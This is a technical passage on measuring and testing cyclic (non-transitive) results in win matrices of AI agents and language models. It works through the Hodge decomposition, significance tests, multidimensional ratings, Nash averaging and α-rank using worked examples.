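Language models that answer the same question separately can't respond to each other, so if the vote shares for their answers added up to more than 2, the judges would probably be changing their priorities from one pair to the next. The total has to be calculated from individual votes, because counting only the majority winner would turn a 67% share into 100%.

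A total below 2 does not identify the cause, since an attack that helps only a little can also produce a weak cycle. Testers can repeat the comparisons with one judge and one type of prompt, which should remove a cycle caused by mixing judges or prompt types. If the cycle remains and the players interact, testers can look for a pattern in A's losses to C and check whether other opponents can copy it.

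## Separating the cyclic part of a win matrix and testing whether it is real

Before looking for the cause of a cycle, testers need to know how strong it is and whether chance could have produced it. The Hodge decomposition helps measure the cycle's strength by splitting a table of log-odds into rating differences and a cyclic part that no rating can express. Jiang, Lim and colleagues brought the method from geometry into ranking in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), and Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to AI agents.

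### Splitting the log-odds

If every pair has played, the calculation takes three steps:

1. Convert each win probability to log-odds.
2. Average each player's row, counting 0 for the player against itself. These averages are the ratings.
3. For each pair, subtract the difference between the two ratings from the log-odds. The remainder is the cyclic part.

In the running example, A's row contains 0, 2 and −1, so A's rating is 1/3. B's row averages 0 and C's averages −1/3. Going around the cycle gives:

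| | Log-odds | Rating difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| B against C | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| C against A | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |

The log-odds sum to 5 around the loop. Rating differences cancel around any loop, so the cyclic part accounts for all 5, or 5/3 per matchup. The previous section built this example from strengths of 1/3, 0 and −1/3 and an attack worth 5/3, and the decomposition recovers those numbers from the results alone. It would give the same numbers if something other than attacks had caused the cycle.

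With more players, the cyclic part for a pair combines all the loops of three that the pair belongs to. If a(i,j) is the log-odds of i against j and there are n players, then

cyclic part for i against j = (1/n) × sum over all players k of [a(i,j) + a(j,k) + a(k,i)]

Each player's row in the cyclic part sums to zero. In the example, A gains 5/3 against B and loses 5/3 against C, so the two cancel in A's average. Because the rows sum to zero, the squares of the rating differences and the squares of the cyclic part add up to the squares of the original log-odds. The squared log-odds in the example total 9, of which the rating differences account for 2/3 and the cyclic part for 25/3.

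These ratings differ somewhat from Elo's. A's rating of 1/3 corresponds to 58 Elo points, whereas the Elo fit put A at +35. The difference arises because Elo matches each player's total wins, while the decomposition matches total log-odds, which grow much faster than wins when a result is lopsided. The two methods nearly agree when all the log-odds are small, as in Xing's example with three answers.

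### How large the cyclic part is

The cyclic share is the cyclic part's fraction of the squared log-odds. It is 25/27, or 93%, in the running example. The first section compared four versions of that example, which differ only in A's result against C:

| A's chance against C | Cyclic part per matchup | Cyclic share | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0 | 0% | no |
| 95% | 1/3 | 2% | no |
| 73% | 1 | 33% | no |
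| 27% | 5/3 | 93% | yes |

A table can have a cyclic part without containing a cycle. With three players, a cyclic share below one-third rules out a cycle, and a share above two-thirds guarantees one. Between those limits, whether there is a cycle depends on the individual results.

The cyclic share doesn't measure how strong a cycle is. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 51% of the time, the three players' ratings are equal and the cyclic share is 100%, but the cyclic part is only 0.04 in log-odds per matchup and hardly matters. Testers should report the size of the cyclic part as well as its share.

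The cyclic share also depends on which players are in the pool. Suppose we add seven weak players to the running example, all even with one another, and A, B and C each beat each of them 98% of the time. The cyclic share falls from 93% to under 3% because a rating fits the 21 new lopsided matchups almost perfectly, but C still beats A nearly three times in four. A small share for a whole leaderboard can therefore hide a large cyclic effect in a particular matchup, so checking the cyclic part pair by pair is a better way to look for a specific weakness.

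Xing calculates how much leaving out the cyclic part worsens predictions. When log-odds are small, the best single rating has an average logistic loss that exceeds the loss from the true probabilities by about one-eighth of the average squared cyclic part, because an error of d in the log-odds adds about d²/8 to the loss near an even match. The rule overestimates the increase for strong cycles. In the running example it gives 0.35, but the actual increase is 0.25, the difference between the losses of 0.683 and 0.438 calculated earlier.

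Older measures use only the winner of each matchup. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith counted cycles of three in 1940, and Patrick Slater later proposed counting the fewest results one would have to reverse to remove every cycle. Finding that minimum is a computationally hard problem, so Slater's count is impractical for large pools. In *The Network HHD* (2020), Strang, Abbott and Thomas prefer the decomposition because it uses the win probabilities and works when some pairs haven't played.

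### Unequal and missing matchups

Real schedules rarely give every pair the same number of games. Jiang and colleagues handle this with weighted least squares, choosing ratings r that minimise

sum over pairs of (games played) × (log-odds − rating difference)²

Row averages no longer solve this problem, but a computer can solve it quickly even for large pools. Weighting by number of games makes statistical sense because log-odds based on more games are more reliable, but it also makes the cyclic share depend on the schedule. If A and C play one game for every ten that each of the other two pairs plays, the share in the running example drops from 93% to 26%, because the ratings, like Elo's, fit the more frequent matchups more closely. Equal weights would avoid this, but a result from three games would then count as much as one from three hundred.

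Undefeated records need special treatment because a win rate of 100% has infinite log-odds. Xing adds half a win to each side, which gives a 10–0 record log-odds of 3.0 and a 100–0 record log-odds of 5.3. Such records can still dominate the squared total, so it is worth checking whether the share changes much without them.

When some pairs have never met, part of the cyclic structure is invisible. Ratings for n players have n−1 free values, so only results beyond the first n−1 pairings can contradict them. If the pairs that played form no loop, ratings fit every result, as with the two-matchup schedules described earlier. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) proves that its tests can't detect anything in this case. Leaderboards usually fall between this case and a complete table. In the Arena votes that Xing analysed, 32 models had enough votes on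 only 74 of their 496 pairs. This left 43 independent loops to examine, compared with 465 in a complete table.

Checking only sets of three players can also miss cycles when some pairs have never played. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each 73% of the time, and no other pairs have played. No three of them have all played one another, so there are no three-player cycles to count, but the log-odds around the loop of four sum to about 4. Jiang and colleagues separate such longer loops from loops of three. As a rough guide, they suggest that if loops of three account for most of the cyclic part, the order of closely ranked players is doubtful but the order of players far apart in the ranking is still reliable.

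Filling in the missing entries also introduces errors. Strang and colleagues show that filling them with random results overstates intransitivity. Filling them with the rating's own predictions understates it, because those predictions have no cyclic part by construction. Lee and Chen instead estimate the missing entries by assuming that a few underlying patterns explain most of the table, as discussed in the next section.

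### Cycles produced by chance

Suppose three players are equally strong and each pair plays an odd number of games, so that someone always comes out ahead. The three results can fall in eight equally likely ways, two of which are cycles, so about one in four such trios will show a cycle by chance. Ten equal players form 120 trios and show 30 of these cycles on average, and 30 equal players show about 1,000.

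False cycles are also common when there is a true order. Suppose A has a 55% chance per game of beating B, as does B against C and A against C. If q is the chance that the better player wins most of the games in a pair, the chance of seeing a cycle is q × (1 − q). With 25 games per pair, q is about 69% and a cycle appears 21% of the time. With 101 games per pair, a cycle still appears 13% of the time.

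We can calculate how many games it takes to tell a 55% win rate from 50%. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of games is then

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the two error rates. Larger differences require fewer games, about 195 for a 60% win rate and 35 for 73%. A language model with 1,000 votes spread evenly over 30 opponents has about 33 votes per pair, slightly too few even for a 73% win rate. Covering all 435 pairs of 30 models with 780 games each would take about 340,000 games. Even then, a cycle of three 55% matchups would pass all three tests only about half the time, because each test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference and 0.8³ is about 51%.

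Noise inflates the cyclic share too. If a complete table of log-odds contains only random error of equal variance, the average cyclic share is 1 − 2/n, because ratings can fit only n−1 of the table's n(n−1)/2 independent numbers. For 30 equal players this is 93%, the same as in the running example. A cyclic share therefore means little without a comparison to the share expected from chance under the same schedule.

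### Testing for a cyclic part

One way to make that comparison is a bootstrap test, which simulates results as if a single rating were correct. Xing's version first fits a Bradley–Terry model and calculates the cyclic share of the actual results. It then draws new results for every pair from the fitted probabilities, keeping the number of games the same, and recalculates the share. After 2,000 repetitions, the p-value is roughly the fraction of simulated shares at least as large as the actual share. In Arena votes, the cyclic share was larger than sampling noise would explain.

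A likelihood-ratio test makes a similar comparison without using the share. It takes the probability of the actual results when every pair has its own win probability, divides it by their probability under the best-fitting rating, and doubles the logarithm of that ratio. If a rating is correct and every pair has played many games, this statistic averages about one per independent loop. Any excess above that estimates the rating's real error. The running example has one loop, and with 20 games per pair its statistic would average about 30, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

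This test needs fewer games than checking each matchup separately because it combines evidence from the whole loop. For a cycle of three 55% matchups, about 260 games per pair, a third of the earlier figure, give an 80% chance of rejecting the rating. A rejection shows that the log-odds don't add, but it doesn't show that there is a cycle.

Counting cycles is a poor way to test for a cyclic pattern. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 players with ten games per pair, using score margins, and put a cyclic pattern into just two trios. Their test, based on the squared errors of the best-fitting rating, detected it 82% of the time. The Kendall–Smith count of cycles detected it 8% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate, because the two real cycles were hard to distinguish among hundreds of false ones.

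The schedule also affects the test. In another of their simulations, the cyclic pattern was among pairs that had played 20 games each, while most other pairs had played five or fewer. The test detected the pattern 11% of the time using all pairs and 68% of the time using only the well-played pairs. Testers who restrict the pairs this way should select them by number of games, not by results, because selecting by results biases the test toward finding cycles.

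All these calculations assume that games are independent, which is doubtful for votes that share a voter or a prompt. Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, simulated equal players with nine comparisons per pair and a correlation of 0.1 between comparisons of the same pair. A Bradley–Terry test of whether players differ at all gave a false positive 59% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Xing's bootstrap also draws votes independently, so related votes could cause it to detect a cyclic part that isn't there.

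Another check is whether the pattern recurs in new results. Singh and Davidov rejected additive ratings in all nine seasons of professional basketball they examined. A team they identified as part of a cycle had a 51% chance of being identified again the next season, compared with 39% for other teams, so being in a cycle one season only weakly predicted being in one the next. This could reflect real change, since teams change their players, or noise, since each pair meets only a few times a season. Repeating the test is more informative for AI models with fixed weights, because they don't change between tournaments. If a cycle among them disappears in a second large set of games under the same conditions, it was probably noise.

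Okahara and colleagues instead estimate the cyclic part with a Bayesian model. This gives a range of plausible values for its size, which is often more useful than a yes-or-no answer about whether it is real.

### Testing for a cycle or for an order

To show that a cycle exists, testers need a null hypothesis that allows any results without a cycle, including those that no rating can reproduce. Toyoda traces an early likelihood-ratio test of this kind to Iverson and Falmagne in 1985. The test compares the best fit among all tables that satisfy weak transitivity with the fit of an unrestricted table. For three players whose results form a cycle, the smallest change that removes it is to move the closest matchup to 50%, so the evidence for the cycle is only as strong as the evidence that this matchup is uneven. In the running example, that matchup is C's 73% against A.

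The test can fail to reject transitivity because there are too few games, so that failure is not evidence of an order. With five games per pair, the test would detect the cycle in the running example only about 6% of the time, because every pair would have to finish 5–0. If failing to reject counted as proof of a reliable order, testers could make that result more likely by collecting less data.

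Toyoda's test, published in September 2026, reverses the hypotheses. It assumes that weak transitivity fails, so a rejection is positive evidence of an order. For every trio, it calculates how far the observed results are from forming a cycle in either direction. Each result that would have to change contributes

2 × games × [x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2 − 2x)]

where x is the observed win rate. If the results show A ahead of B, B ahead of C and A ahead of C, a cycle could arise by changing A's result against C alone, or by changing the other two. The test takes the cheaper option, finds the smallest such value over all trios, and rejects intransitivity at the 5% level if that value exceeds 4.23. When every favourite has won exactly 60% of its games, this takes about 105 games per pair, and at 55% it takes about 420.

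The threshold is the same for any number of players. One doubtful trio prevents a rejection, so adding trios can't make a false claim of order more likely, but it makes a true order harder to confirm. Toyoda simulated tables in which every favourite won 60% of the time and one trio formed a cycle. With 100 to 900 games per pair, none of the 2,000 simulations in any setting led to a false claim of order. The test requires the same number of games for every pair and no missing pairs, which rules out most public leaderboards.

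Luo and Liu test a much weaker claim, that ratings explain more of the results than they would if the winners were random. They keep the size of every result, flip its direction at random many times, and check how often the ratings explain as large a share as they did of the real results. This helps because a fitting program will return a ranking even from random results. Passing the test doesn't rule out cycles, since ratings can explain much of a table that also contains some. Small groups can't pass. With one game per pair, three players in perfect order give a p-value of 75%, because six of the eight possible patterns are perfect orders. The p-value falls to 4% with eleven such trios that share one player.

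Even strong evidence of a transitive order applies only to the players and conditions in the data. Pooling votes on code and creative writing can hide a cycle that occurs only in code. No test can find a cycle that includes an opponent missing from the data, such as one trained specifically to beat the top-rated player.

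## Ratings that give each player several numbers

The Hodge decomposition measures the cyclic part of results already in the table, but it doesn't predict what will happen when two players meet for the first time. Vector ratings are meant to predict this by giving each player a few numbers and calculating the cyclic part of a matchup from both players' numbers.

The formula has to be antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the players reverses the sign of the log-odds. A difference between two ratings meets this requirement but can't produce a cycle. The simplest formula that can do both gives each player two numbers, x and y:

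log-odds of i against j = x_i × y_j − x_j × y_i

The models below all build on this expression but differ in what they add to it and in how they avoid fitting the extra numbers to noise.

### Blades and chests

Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims proposed the blade-chest model in 2016. Each player has a "blade", which represents its attack, and a "chest", which represents what opponents can hit. Lee and Chen give the inner-product version of the model, which in log-odds is

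log-odds of i against j = blade_i · chest_j − blade_j · chest_i

Each blade and each chest is a list of K numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A player therefore has 2K numbers. With K = 1, this is the expression above, and the following values reproduce the running example exactly:

| | Blade | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −1 |

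A's log-odds of beating B are 1×2 − 0×0 = 2, B's of beating C are 0×(−1) − (−1)×2 = 2, and C's of beating A are (−1)×0 − 1×(−1) = 1.

Ordinary ratings are the special case in which every chest equals 1. The log-odds are then the difference between the two players' blades, which is the Bradley–Terry model. A standard theorem that Bertrand and colleagues use implies that n/2 blade-chest pairs per player are enough to reproduce any table of log-odds among n players. A close fit is therefore weak evidence for the model unless each player has only a few values.

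Chen and Joachims fit the model by making the observed results as probable as possible, with a penalty to discourage overfitting. Lee and Chen object that this optimization problem isn't convex, so a fitting program can stop at a solution that isn't the best.

### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues keep the Elo rating and use the extra numbers only for what it misses. In its simplest form, their multidimensional Elo gives each player a rating r and a vector (x, y):

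log-odds of i against j = r_i − r_j + x_i × y_j − x_j × y_i

With k such vectors, the model has 2k + 1 numbers per player. Its cyclic term is the same as blade-chest's, so the two formulas are identical for the versions of blade-chest that also include a rating.

If we draw each player's vector as an arrow from the origin, the size of the cyclic term equals the area of the parallelogram that the two arrows span. The term is positive if j's arrow lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from i's, and negative if it lies less than half a turn clockwise. When the arrows point in the same direction, the area is zero and only the ratings matter. For arrows of a given length, the effect is largest when they are at right angles.

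In the running example, the ratings are 1/3, 0 and −1/3, and each player has a cyclic advantage of 5/3 over the next. Three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, can represent these cyclic advantages. The area for each pair is the squared length times sin 120° ≈ 0.866, so the squared length must be (5/3)/0.866 ≈ 1.92.

| | Rating | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 1.39 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −0.69 | 1.20 |
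| C | −0.33 | −0.69 | −1.20 |

A's log-odds against B are 0.33 + 1.67 = 2, B's against C are also 2, and C's against A are −0.67 + 1.67 = 1. The model reproduces the three win rates, 88%, 88% and 73%. Balduzzi and colleagues also require the coordinates to be uncorrelated with the ratings, but three players are too few for that, so this fit omits the condition.

Players can have nonzero vectors without forming a cycle. In the version of the example where A beats C 73% of the time, the vectors are also 120 degrees apart, each with a squared length of 1.15, but the ratings of 1, 0 and −1 are far enough apart that A still beats C.

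The model can learn from one match at a time. After each match, it updates the ratings as Elo does. It then uses the surprise, meaning the result minus the expected result, to change the first player's vector by

change in (x_i, y_i) = step size × surprise × (y_j, −x_j)

The opponent's vector changes in the corresponding way. An unexpected win moves the winner's vector in the direction that gives the largest advantage over that opponent, which also improves the winner's predicted results against other players whose vectors point the same way as the opponent's. The vectors must start with small random values, because if they all started at zero, every change would be zero.

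### The Go test

Balduzzi and colleagues also fitted this model to the eight Go programs mentioned earlier, Zen and seven variants of AlphaGo. To measure error, they squared the difference between each predicted and observed win rate, added up the squares over the whole table and took the square root. The error was 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for multidimensional Elo with one vector per program. If every matchup had the same error, it would be about 11 percentage points for Elo and 5 for multidimensional Elo.

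One of the two AlphaGo variants in the cycle described earlier used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other used a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Matchup | Observed | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant beats policy variant | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy variant beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value variant | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Multidimensional Elo predicts the right favourite in all three matchups, including the first and third, which Elo gets wrong. These three of the 28 matchups account for about 62% of Elo's total squared error and about three-quarters of the improvement. In the other 25, the typical error falls only from about 7 points to 5.

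Each model's errors are measured against the same win rates it was fitted to, not against held-out data. Multidimensional Elo should fit those win rates at least as well as Elo, because it becomes Elo when all the vectors are zero.

The model also has many more numbers to adjust. With three for each of the eight programs, it uses 24 numbers to predict 28 matchups. Six of the 24 are redundant, because we can shift the ratings or move, turn and stretch the set of arrows in ways that change no prediction. This leaves 18 free numbers, compared with 7 for Elo. With only three or four players, the model can fit any table exactly, so its perfect fit to the running example was guaranteed.

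This flexibility lets the model fit even noise. If everything Elo missed were random noise of equal size in each matchup, the best single set of vectors would still remove about 70% of the squared error on average, by a rough calculation. In the Go test, it removed 83%. The test shows that the model can represent a cycle among real programs, but it provides little evidence of how well the model would predict new games.

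### Strength and consistency

The disc rating from Bertrand and colleagues drops the separate Elo rating and uses only terms of the form u_i × v_j − u_j × v_i, so k terms take 2k numbers per player. With k = 1, it has the same formula as blade-chest with K = 1, and the blades and chests in the earlier table are also a disc rating of the running example.

The new part is the interpretation. Suppose every player's v is positive. We can then call v the player's consistency and u/v its strength, and rewrite the formula as

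log-odds of i against j = consistency_i × consistency_j × (strength_i − strength_j)

The stronger player is always the favourite, so there is a clear ranking. A more consistent player more reliably beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones.

In Xing's example, A beats both B and C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, but a Bradley–Terry fit wrongly puts B first. Giving each player a consistency as well as a strength solves this problem. If A, B and C have strengths of 2, 1 and 0 and consistencies of 0.2, 2 and 1, the log-odds are 0.4 for A against B, 0.4 for A against C and 2 for B against C. These match all three results and put A first. A wins only 60% of the time because its consistency is low.

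Each player beats everyone whose arrow lies within the next half turn counterclockwise. If some choice of axes makes every v positive, all the arrows fit within half a turn, and their order is a ranking. If no choice does, the arrows surround the origin, and each player beats the next all the way round, forming a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, a single disc always gives either a complete ranking or a cycle through all the players.

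A single disc can't describe a pool in which some players form a cycle and another player beats all of them. That takes more terms, which are harder to interpret separately. Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, construct a set of results that has no cycle but splits into two cyclic discs. They also show that when one disc in a split is transitive, it can put players in the wrong order, as can the rating part of multidimensional Elo. Adding up all the terms and checking the predicted favourites is a safer way to find out whether a fitted model contains a cycle.

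### Limiting the total instead of the number of terms

The models so far require someone to choose how many vectors each player gets. Lee and Chen instead let every pair of players have its own log-odds, then limit the complexity of the whole table by capping its nuclear norm, the sum of the sizes of all the x-and-y terms needed to build it. The cap leaves room for a few strong patterns but usually not for a separate explanation of every result.

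The fitting program repeats two steps. It first changes the log-odds to make the observed results more probable. Then, if the table exceeds the limit, it shrinks every term by the same amount and drops any that reach zero. Unlike the blade-chest problem, this one is convex, so the program can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

Lee and Chen also prove that, for tables of a given complexity, the mean squared error in the estimated win probabilities is at most proportional to 1/√(matches per player), so halving it can take four times as many matches. No method can improve on that rate in general. The main proof assumes that all pairs of players are about equally likely to play each other, which is usually untrue in real tournaments.

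| Model | Log-odds of i against j | Numbers per player |
|---|---|---|
| Elo or Bradley–Terry | rating difference | 1 |
| Blade-chest, without a rating | K terms | 2K |
| Multidimensional Elo | rating difference + k terms | 2k + 1 |
| Disc rating | k terms | 2k |
| Lee and Chen | as many terms as the limit allows | not fixed |

### Predictions on held-out data

Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the matchups in each table, fitted several models to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They began with artificial tables without noise, mixing log-odds from ordinary ratings with log-odds from a purely cyclic disc. Converted to typical errors in percentage points, the results on the hidden matchups were:

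| Weight on ratings | Elo | One disc | Two discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 50% | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| 25% | 25 | 11 | 2 |
| 0% | 28 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

One disc predicts well when the results come entirely from ratings or entirely from a cycle. It barely improves on Elo when the two have equal weight, because it has to use the same two numbers for both. Two discs do much better but use four numbers per player.

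Multidimensional Elo should predict these mixtures almost perfectly with three numbers per player, because its formula has exactly the same form. In the published comparison, it did no better than one disc, apparently because Bertrand and colleagues fitted their version to win probabilities instead of log-odds. That version had a typical error of 5 points even when the results came entirely from ratings, although the original model includes Elo as a special case and could have matched Elo there. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the disc rating is better than the model Balduzzi and colleagues proposed.

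The disc rating usually predicted hidden matchups in tables of results between game-playing programs better than Elo did, with the largest gains in games known for cycles, such as simplified poker. On tables filled with random numbers, predictions got worse as the models got larger. Extra terms also did not improve predictions in Connect Four or a small version of the board game Quoridor, and the researchers could not explain why.

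Vadori and Savani compare fits more broadly. For nine sets of 50 to 100 players, they checked how often each model picked the right favourite. On average, Elo was right 84% of the time, while multidimensional Elo and the disc rating, with three terms each, were right 94% and 95% of the time. Their own method, a neural network that prioritises getting favourites right, reached 97%. These figures, from their main table, cover the same results used to fit the models, so the gap between Elo and the rest probably overstates the gain on new matchups.

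Human results are harder because most pairs never play. Lee and Chen held out 30% of the matches in two sets of professional results:

| | StarCraft II | Men's tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs that had played | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Winners predicted by Bradley–Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |
| Winners predicted by their model | 76.6% | 65.2% |

The StarCraft result is the strongest evidence here that a model that gives each player several numbers can predict real data better than one with a single rating. But the test set held out individual matches rather than every match between a given pair, so some pairs in it also appeared in the training data. Part of the gain may come from fitting those pairs' earlier results, which wouldn't help predict matches between players who have never met. Better prediction also doesn't prove that there are cycles, just as a poor Bradley–Terry fit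 doesn't.

Lee and Chen interpret the tennis result as a sign of fewer cycles, and it is consistent with that. Their limit may also be partly responsible, because it applies to ordinary rating differences as well as to cycles. At the limit chosen for tennis, the standard deviation of players' ratings could be only about 0.2 in log-odds, even if the model used its whole allowance on ratings. The model would then give a player rated one standard deviation above an opponent just a 55% chance of winning.

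Bertrand and colleagues found that their disc rating overfitted human StarCraft results, so they added a penalty for moving any player's consistency away from 1. When every consistency is 1, the model is ordinary Elo, and the penalty keeps players with few matches close to that. They chose the size of the penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly hides part of the data and tests predictions on it. The resulting model could predict somewhat better than Elo, but the gain was smaller than for game-playing programs. This kind of penalty seems a sensible default when data are sparse, since a model should depart from a single rating only when the data support it.

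### Coordinates without names

It is tempting to read a player's coordinates as skills. In the blade-chest table for the running example, A has a blade of 1 and no chest, which suggests that A attacks well and has nothing for opponents to hit. But turning all three arrows by 90 degrees gives these values:

| | Blade | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −1 |

A's blade is now zero, but every prediction is the same because turning all the arrows together doesn't change the areas between them. Doubling every blade and halving every chest also leaves every prediction unchanged. We therefore can't determine which version is right from match data, however much we collect.

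The same is true of strength and consistency. Strengths of 0.29, 0.25 and 0 with consistencies of 1.4, 8 and 1 also fit the three results in Xing's example. The order of strengths is unchanged, but A is now more consistent than C, whereas before it was much less consistent. A fitting program can follow a convention that always selects the same version, but that doesn't give the numbers a meaning.

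Neither win probabilities nor the size of the cyclic part for a pair has this problem. Testers who want to know why C beats A must look at the games or test specific skills. The score profiles discussed later start from named tasks, so their coordinates already have names.

### New players and the choice of matches

An ordinary rating for a new player needs only results against opponents whose ratings are known. Multidimensional Elo with one vector per player has three unknown numbers for a newcomer, so it needs results against at least three opponents whose vectors do not all end on one straight line. Ten near-copies of one opponent are not enough, because results against them all measure nearly the same combination of the three numbers.

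Suppose D joins the running example and wins half its games against A and half against B. D's log-odds against C then equal three times D's rating, but these results fit any rating, given a suitable vector, so D could be almost certain to beat C or almost certain to lose. A program that keeps D's vector at zero until there is more evidence would predict a 62% chance of beating C, but that prediction depends on the assumption that D has no unusual strengths or weaknesses. This is a serious limitation for safety testing, where the most worrying opponent may be a new one trained to exploit a particular system.

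Choosing matches carefully can reduce the number needed to find the best player. *Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheduler for both Elo and multidimensional Elo. It keeps a list of players who could still be the best. A player stays on the list if its predicted log-odds of beating each other player, plus an allowance for uncertainty, are above zero. The scheduler then pairs the two players on the list whose matchup is most uncertain, given who has played whom so far.

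In tests on six games with cycles, the version for multidimensional Elo used fewer matches on low-rated players than the alternatives. It also found the top-rated player in five of the six games. The exception was Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, where a large group of strategies beat one another in cycles. "Top-rated" here means rated highest by a fitted multidimensional Elo model, and that player isn't necessarily the hardest to beat.

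The researchers' mathematical guarantee covers only the version for ordinary Elo. The running example shows why a cycle is a problem. A's worst matchup has log-odds of −1, while B's and C's are both −2. Once the allowance falls below 2, B and C drop off the list and A has nobody left to play. Once it falls below 1, A drops off too. A scheduler meant to find weaknesses should instead keep testing the top player against low-rated opponents with different styles.

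### Why vectors don't give a ranking

Multidimensional Elo still gives each player a rating, and sorting by it puts A first in the running example. A's rating is only its average log-odds against this particular pool, so it has the same problems with copies and schedules as an ordinary rating. The vectors correct predictions for individual matchups but don't change this order.

Vadori and Savani show that, when there are no cycles, compressing the win rates before fitting Elo is enough to get the order right. Compression makes a 60% favourite count for almost as much as a 90% favourite. With enough of it, the ratings rank players by how many opponents they usually beat. In Xing's example, A beats two opponents, B beats one and C beats none, so A correctly comes first. In the running example, each player beats one other, so all three tie.

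Lee and Chen say that their model has no well-defined overall ranking. They suggest choosing a group of players and scoring each one by its average strength within that group. This gives a usable order, but one that depends on the group. A full set of predicted win rates can show that C beats A and A beats B, but ranking the three still requires deciding how much each opponent should count.

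## Rankings computed from an equilibrium or a vote

An ordinary average counts every opponent equally, so copies of an opponent distort it. Other methods calculate each opponent's weight from the win matrix, or treat the results as votes and apply an election rule.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues turn the log-odds table into a game. Two people each pick a player without seeing the other's choice, and each receives the log-odds of their own player winning. They may pick at random, with any weights. If one player is the favourite against everyone, both people should always pick it. Otherwise the best choice is a mix of players that no single player beats on average, called a Nash equilibrium. Some tables have several such mixes, so Balduzzi and colleagues use the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads its weight most evenly. A player's rating, called its Nash average, is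 its average log-odds against that mix.

In the running example, the mix must leave each player with an average of zero:

- for A: 2 × (weight of B) − 1 × (weight of C) = 0
- for B: −2 × (weight of A) + 2 × (weight of C) = 0
- for C: 1 × (weight of A) − 2 × (weight of B) = 0

The solution is 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C, and all three players have a rating of 0. In a cycle of three, each player's weight is proportional to the log-odds between the other two. B has the smallest weight because C against A is the closest matchup, not because B is the weakest player.

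If we add a copy of C, the weights become 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The two Cs split C's old weight, and every rating is still 0. Under Elo, the same copy put B 82 points above A. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding exact copies never changes any Nash average.

Players who lose to the mix on average get no weight, so adding them changes nothing either. This keeps weak players from inflating anyone's rating, but it can also hide a weakness. Suppose D beats A 73% of the time and loses to B and C 88% of the time. D's average against the mix is 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.8, so D gets no weight and A's Nash average stays at 0, even though A now has a second opponent that usually beats it.

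### The Atari reanalysis

The same idea works for scores on tasks. One side picks an agent, the other picks the task that agent will do worst on, and the equilibrium gives weights to both agents and tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to published results for 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games, after rescaling each game's scores to run from 0 to 1.

The human baseline scored 0.47 by plain average, below the best agent's 0.76, but tied for first with four AI agents by Nash average, at 0.354. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the agents' results looked superhuman because the set of games was skewed towards what those agents did well. The tied agents predate DeepMind's Agent57, which outperformed the human benchmark in 2020.

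The tie also depends on only five of the 54 games: Double Dunk, Centipede, Private Eye, Asterix and Montezuma's Revenge. The others had no weight. On Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, the 20 agents averaged less than a tenth of the top score. The method itself also produces a tie at the top, because all agents with weight in an equilibrium must have the same rating.

Lanctot and colleagues tested how stable such results are. With eight AI agents on 54 Atari games, the equilibrium produced a four-way tie and used only four games. They then added a human baseline and an agent that acts at random. The human replaced one of the four tied agents, and the equilibrium again used four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. Without rescaling, all the weight would fall on Skiing because its raw scores are large negative numbers.

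The human's place at the top is therefore a worst-case result. Those agents had serious gaps that a plain average concealed, but they could still have been better than people at a typical Atari game. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the method takes the choice of task weights away from users, who may have good reasons to prefer different ones.

### α-rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) replaces the equilibrium with a model of evolution. The model starts with a population in which everyone uses the same agent. Occasionally one individual switches to a different agent, which either spreads to the whole population or dies out. An agent's score is the share of time the population spends using it in the long run.

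Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, give the chance that a newcomer takes over:

(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−αmd))

Here d is the newcomer's payoff advantage, m is the population size and α sets how strongly evolution favours the better agent. When α is very large, a newcomer that beats the current agent always takes over and one that loses never does, so only the sign of d matters.

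In the running example, C replaces A, B replaces C and A replaces B. These replacements are equally likely, so each player scores one-third. If another player beat all three, the population would eventually adopt it and never switch back, so A, B and C would each score zero.

Adding D, the player that beats only A, changes the α-rank scores, whereas it leaves the Nash averaging scores unchanged. With a large α, the scores become 20% for A, 40% for B, 30% for C and 10% for D. But adding a copy of an existing player also changes the α-rank scores. If we add a copy of C instead of D, the scores are 20% for A, 40% for B and 20% for each C. Two opponents can now replace A, so the population leaves A twice as quickly. B comes first only because of which player was added, as it did under Elo.

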